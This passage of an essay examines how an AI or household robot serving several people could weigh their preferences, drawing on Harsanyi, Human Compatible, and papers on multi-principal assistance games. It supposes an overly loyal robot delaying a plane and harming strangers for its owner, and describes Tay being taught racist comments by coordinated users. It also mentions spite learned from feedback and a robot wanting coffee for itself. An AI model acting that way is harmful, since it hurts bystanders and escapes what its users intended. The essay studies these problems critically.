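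The book concludes that loyalty can't work unless the robot gives some weight to other people's preferences. A loyal robot that always stayed within the limits, instead of weighing the penalty for breaking them against the benefit, would do better than the one in the example. But its designer would have to foresee the harmful acts, and might not think to forbid delaying a plane to save a dinner.

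### Adding people up

A robot could instead maximise the sum of everyone's rewards. The economist John Harsanyi proved that an agent acting for a group must maximise a weighted sum of the members' utilities if it is indifferent between two options whenever every member is, and if some weaker conditions hold. He also argued that an impartial agent should weight people equally.

*Human Compatible* points out that the proof assumes everyone starts with the same beliefs. If Alice is sure it will rain and wants to see a film, while Bob is sure it will be sunny and wants to go to the beach, a robot can please both by promising the film if it rains and the beach if it doesn't, because each expects to get their way. In general, when people's beliefs differ, each person's weight changes over time in proportion to how well their beliefs predicted what happened. So the robot favours Alice on rainy days,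 although nobody decided that she mattered more.

Adding rewards also requires a common scale. Alice may value a lollipop at 1 and a pinprick at −1, or at 1,000 and −1,000, and in both cases she will accept one pinprick for one lollipop. Her choices among her own options can't show which scale is right, but the sum depends on it. The economists William Stanley Jevons and Kenneth Arrow thought such comparisons impossible or meaningless. But Russell expects people's scales to differ, though not usually by large factors, and suggests comparing pleasures and pains with something everyone has, such as five more minutes of waiting at an airport. Minutes would work at the checkout, where Ana and Ben could both lose time, but it is harder to see how they would measure what the farmer felt.

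Even with a common scale, a robot that serves everyone equally may not serve its owner at all. For example, Harriet might come home hungry, only for Robbie to tell her that he is leaving because people in Somalia need him more. *Human Compatible* suggests giving Robbie some extra loyalty to Harriet, perhaps related to what she paid for him.

Giving Harriet's wants extra weight isn't enough to make Robbie loyal to the right degree. Suppose dinner is worth 1 to Harriet and Robbie's help in Somalia is worth 20 to the people there. He stays to cook only if he weights Harriet at more than 20 times a stranger. But if delaying the plane is worth 1 to her and is 15 worse for the passengers altogether, that weighting would also make him delay it. Most people would want Robbie to cook the dinner and leave the plane alone. To do both, he has to treat harming strangers differently from not helping them.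 This is one of the agent-relative constraints that a single ranking of outcomes represents poorly.

The sum can also favour selfish people. Suppose Bob's reward is his own well-being plus half of Alice's, and Alice's reward is only her own well-being. The sum counts each unit of Alice's well-being as 1.5 and each unit of Bob's as 1, so the robot gives any spare cup of coffee to Alice. Russell replies that Bob would be at peace with this, since he is happier overall when she has it, and asks the reader to imagine that Alice is Bob's newborn daughter. The reply is less convincing if Alice is a selfish colleague whom Bob likes.

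### Leaving out envy and malice

Harsanyi proposed ignoring people's wishes for others to be worse off, because goodwill towards one person can't oblige anyone to help that person hurt a third. Russell's slides *Provably Beneficial AI* (2019) recommend setting such preferences to zero, and list pride and envy along with sadism. In the wealth example, the sum then counts each unit of anyone's wealth as 1, so the robot will again do the work that makes Ana 10 richer.

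*Human Compatible*, published later that year, is more careful. It allows designers a cautious "thumb on the scales" against malice but sees difficulties in doing the same for pride and envy. One is that behaviour may not separate envy from affection. The book's formula for Ana's utility starts with her own well-being and adds a caring factor times Ben's. It then subtracts an envy factor times Ben's lead over her and adds a pride factor times her lead over Ben. Here are two versions of Ana, with well-being measured by wealth:

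| | Caring | Envy plus pride | Utility | Utility without envy and pride |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent Ana | 0 | 4 | 5 × Ana's − 4 × Ben's | Ana's |
| Affectionate Ana | 1 | 9 | 10 × Ana's − 8 × Ben's | Ana's + Ben's |

Both utilities are multiples of "Ana's wealth minus 0.8 times Ben's", so the two Anas would make the same choices, and no one could tell them apart from a recording of those choices. But once the designer removes envy and pride, a robot should spend 5 of the affectionate Ana's wealth to give Ben 10, and should not do so for the indifferent Ana. The designer can remove the entire −0.8 without knowing which Ana is real, but that treats both as indifferent and ignores the affection one of them has for Ben.

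The economist Yew-Kwang Ng would accept this loss. Ng argues that social evaluation should ignore altruism and malice where they make people's preferences diverge from their own welfare. This would also stop the sum from favouring Alice because Bob is fond of her. Ng's rule still seems to count anything that affects a person's own welfare, so if Ben's success made Ana miserable, her misery would count. A designer would need to know whether Ana suffers when Ben does well or only prefers that he didn't.

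Russell also worries that pride and envy may be essential to self-esteem, especially in forms such as self-respect and admiration for others. Pride and envy may also be hard to separate from a sense of fairness. Jens Tyssedal argues that, over evolutionary time, the advantages of cooperating on good terms strengthened people's concern for their relative position as well as their readiness to share equally. If Ana objects that Ben has ten times what she has, the −0.8 in her reward could reflect envy or an objection to inequality, and a filter for envy might remove both.

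Filtering can happen during training too. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* lists human preferences among the possible sources of spite in AI, and suggests filtering out human feedback that could select for it. A less spiteful system might be easier to exploit, though the Center doesn't currently expect this risk to outweigh the benefits. Unlike Ana's loyal robot, a system that acquired spite from human feedback might be spiteful on its own behalf, as the coffee robot wanted coffee for itself.

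### Why people may misreport what they want

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggested that CIRL could be extended to a robot that serves several people with competing objectives. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) studies this case. Each person has a private reward, and the robot tries to maximise a combination of these rewards, such as their sum or the smallest one. The robot no longer has the same reward as any one person, so the game is not fully cooperative. In CIRL, H teaches R as well as she can because R will use what it learns for her, but when R serves several people, Ana may do better by teaching it something false.

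Suppose Ana wants music in the kitchen at volume 6 and Ben wants it at 2, on a scale from 0 to 10. Each sets the volume once while the robot watches, and the robot then plays at the average. If both are honest, it plays at 4. If Ana knows that Ben will choose 2, she can choose 10, which moves the average to 6. Ben's best reply is then 0, which brings the average to 5. The robot has also learned the wrong preference for each of them, so when Ben goes out, it plays music at 10 for Ana, who wanted 6.

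Ana gets 10 by doubling the average she wants and subtracting what Ben shows. The group's follow-up paper later that year, *Multi-Principal Assistance Games: Definition and Collegial Mechanisms* (Fickinger, Critch and colleagues, 2020), uses the same calculation against a common family of IRL methods. These methods look for a reward whose best policy matches the average features of all the demonstrations, so a person can pull the average her way by exaggerating how much she likes something. The paper shows that a computer can find the best misleading demonstration quickly, so the difficulty of the calculation won't protect the robot.

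Whether a person benefits from misleading the robot depends on what the other people want. The first paper tested this on a small grid, keeping one simulated person's wants fixed and varying the other's. When their wants overlapped, her best demonstration was honest. When the other person cared only about a feature that was worthless to her, her best demonstration differed from the route she would have taken alone.

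A better learning method wouldn't remove the problem. Both papers apply theorems by the philosopher Allan Gibbard to robots that learn from several people. Suppose a designer wants each person to have a best way to act that doesn't depend on what the others do. If the robot responds to the demonstrations without randomness, and people care little about the demonstrations themselves, the designer must either limit the robot to two possible outcomes or let one person choose the outcome. Letting the robot choose partly at random adds only mixtures of rules like these.

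People have less reason to exaggerate when they have to live with their own demonstrations. Suppose Ana wants the volume at 6 and has to listen to whatever she sets while the robot watches. Each notch she goes above 6 moves the robot's average half a notch closer to what she wants. If an extra notch during her demonstration bothers her more than half as much as a notch of error in the robot's later setting, she does best to set it to 6. With ten people in the kitchen, each extra notch would move the average by only a tenth of a notch, so a much smaller discomfort would keep her honest.

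The follow-up paper calculates how much this helps in a vote. Three people choose among three options, the one with the most votes wins, and the robot breaks ties at random. Suppose the options are worth 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 to Ana, and the other two people cast one vote each for her second and third choices. An honest vote makes a three-way tie, worth 1/3 on average, so she does better to vote for her second choice and get 0.4. Now suppose she has to live with an option once herself to vote for it, and this counts as much as the final result. An honest vote is then worth 0.5 + 0.33 = 0.83 and a vote for her second choice is worth 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8, so she does better to be honest. The share of possible preferences that sometimes give a voter a reason to lie falls from 1/3 to 1/9.

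A robot may act for years on what it learned in an afternoon, in which case the demonstration matters very little compared with what follows. Pranks are even harder to prevent, because pranksters enjoy the demonstration. Fickinger, Critch and colleagues recall Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016 to learn from its conversations. A group of users who knew it was learning from them sent it large numbers of extreme messages, and in less than a day they had taught it to make racist comments.

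Honest behaviour may not be enough either. Suppose the robot can make one pot of a drink for Ana and Ben.

| | Coffee | Tea | Juice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Ben | 0 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Sum | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.6 |

Ana always chooses coffee and Ben always chooses juice, so a robot that watches them will never learn that tea is the best compromise. Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues prove that a robot needs to watch only briefly when it serves one person who always picks her favourite, but that with several people the loss can keep growing for as long as the robot acts. Their remedy is for the robot to carry out a person's choice only the first time she makes it. Ana can have coffee once, and then she has to show the robot her second choice.

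None of this removes envy, since an honest Ana may still want Ben's wealth destroyed. If the robot discounts envy, she also has a new reason to mislead it. For example, if it ignores her wish that Ben not have the corner office, she can claim she needs the office for its light.

The robot that Heitzig and Potham propose never learns anyone's actual goals, so nobody gains by lying about them. But it can't find out that Ana and Ben would both be content with tea.

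### Agreed rules and roles

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues reject the idea that a robot serving many people should maximise their combined preferences. They argue that people's combined expressed preferences may not track their welfare or what they would accept as right, that optimising them is intractable, and that doing so gives people reasons to misreport their preferences. They would instead have each AI system follow standards suited to its role, which everyone with a stake in the system would negotiate. They present the paper as a critical review and research agenda, not a decisive argument.

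At the checkout, the standard might be that whoever arrived first goes first. This standard picks people out by description, so Ana and Ben can both want it even though their first-person wants conflict. The robot doesn't need to know how much each of them minds waiting, and neither can gain a place by exaggerating. A shopping robot could still be loyal to Ana by looking for an empty checkout for her, but it couldn't push past Ben. The drawback for Ana is that she can't go first to catch her train unless the rule allows for that.

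Even envious people have reason to accept some rules. If Ana's and Ben's robots will both destroy wealth, each person loses 3, so both should welcome a ban. But if only Ana has a robot, she gains 3 without a ban and has no selfish reason to agree to one unless Ben pays her. If he pays her 2, her reward rises by 2 + 0.8 × 2 = 3.6, more than the 3 she would gain from destruction, and his falls by 3.6, less than the 6 he would otherwise lose. Both would accept this deal even though it is extortion, so the negotiation needs its own standards, such as a rule against profiting from threats.

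One such standard is to ask what Ana would accept if she didn't know whether she would be the person with the robot. She would then have an even chance of gaining 3 or losing 6, for an average of −1.5, and would want the ban. In the notation of centred worlds, she gives probability 1/2 each to (w, Ana) and (w, Ben), and averages u(w, i) over i. Whatever the rule, this average is half the sum, which here is −3. Harsanyi used this kind of reasoning to defend adding up people's utilities. An agreement between people who don't know who they are therefore brings back the total that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues wanted to avoid. The agreement they propose can differ from that total only if people know their own positions and can refuse terms that treat them badly, and the payment example shows that the person making the threat can refuse too.

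### One model learned from many people

So far, the robot has kept a separate reward for each person. But Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that designers using current alignment methods often train one reward model on many people's judgments. First-person wants then cause a new kind of mistake. Suppose a designer records a robot's coffee deliveries and what the person who asked for each one thought of it.

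| Who asked | Who got the cup | Recordings | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Ana | 30 | Good |
| Ana | Ben | 30 | Bad |
| Ben | Ben | 10 | Good |
| Ben | Ana | 10 | Bad |

If the model has the absolute labels "Ana has the cup" and "Ben has the cup" but no record of who asked, it scores Ana having the cup 0.75 and Ben having it 0.25, because 30 of the 40 deliveries to Ana were good and 10 of the 40 to Ben. When Ben asks for coffee, the robot takes it to Ana, because she asked more often in the recordings and the scores therefore favor her whoever is asking. If they had asked equally often in the recordings, both scores would be 0.5, and the robot would have no basis for choosing between them, as at the checkout.

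Adding the name of the person who asked corrects this for Ana and Ben. The model can learn "if Ana asks, Ana has the cup; if Ben asks, Ben has the cup", which fits all 80 recordings. But that rule doesn't cover Carla when she moves in and asks for coffee. The rule "whoever asked has the cup" fits the recordings equally well and also works for Carla. In every recording, the speaker wants their own coffee, and a model can represent this shared pattern only relative to the speaker.

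The designer then has to tie "the speaker" to a specific person. When Carla asks, the robot should write her name into the reward for that request and keep it there. If it waited until delivery to fill in the speaker and Ben spoke in the meantime, the cup would go to Ben.

Pooling recordings of what people do can bring back the original coffee problem. When R watched only H, "H has coffee" and "the one acting has coffee" fitted equally well. If R watches Ana make coffee for Ana and Ben make coffee for Ben, neither "Ana has coffee" nor "Ben has coffee" fits both recordings, but "the one acting has coffee" does. Adding demonstrators therefore favors the wrong rule, under which R would get coffee for itself. Recordings in which R acts and a person judges the result avoid this problem, because the one acting is not the one who asked. A designer who has only demonstrations can define the slot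 in "___ has coffee" as the person whose want it is, and forbid R to fill it with itself.

People make this change of reference without noticing. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, de Font-Reaulx (2025) writes that he wants no scorpion in his bedroom, though he has never had occasion to show it. He is also confident that Emmanuel Macron's cousin wants none in his. If the want carried over with an absolute label, the cousin's want would be about de Font-Reaulx's bedroom in Michigan instead of the cousin's own.

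De Font-Reaulx explains the inference by the cousin's more basic values, such as health. An outcome's value to a person is its worth in itself plus the difference it makes to other things the person values. For example, suppose flu is worth −10 to Miriam, and a vaccine would lower her risk from 20% to 5%. Being vaccinated is worth 0.15 × 10 = 1.5 to her, but nothing to someone already immune. A model would be wrong about the immune person if it had learned "each person wants to be vaccinated", but right if it had learned "each person wants to avoid flu" and used his risk instead of Miriam's. De Font-Reaulx doubts that population statistics can replace this reasoning, because many wants depend on personal circumstances and some outcomes have no precedent.

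Population data can still provide a starting point. *Human Compatible* imagines household robots in Berkeley learning that Green Party members are more likely to be vegetarian. A new robot in a Green household can begin with that expectation and drop it if the owner turns out to like steak.

Some wants should keep the same reference whoever the speaker is. Suppose Ana and her sister both want Ruth, their mother, to have the comfortable chair. Both "Ruth has the chair" and "the speaker's mother has the chair" fit what each sister wants, so the robot can't tell which is right if it learns only from them. The evidence favours the first if Ana's husband also wants Ruth to have the chair, and the second if Carla wants it for her own mother. A designer who pools data should therefore include people who have different relationships to whoever the want might be about.
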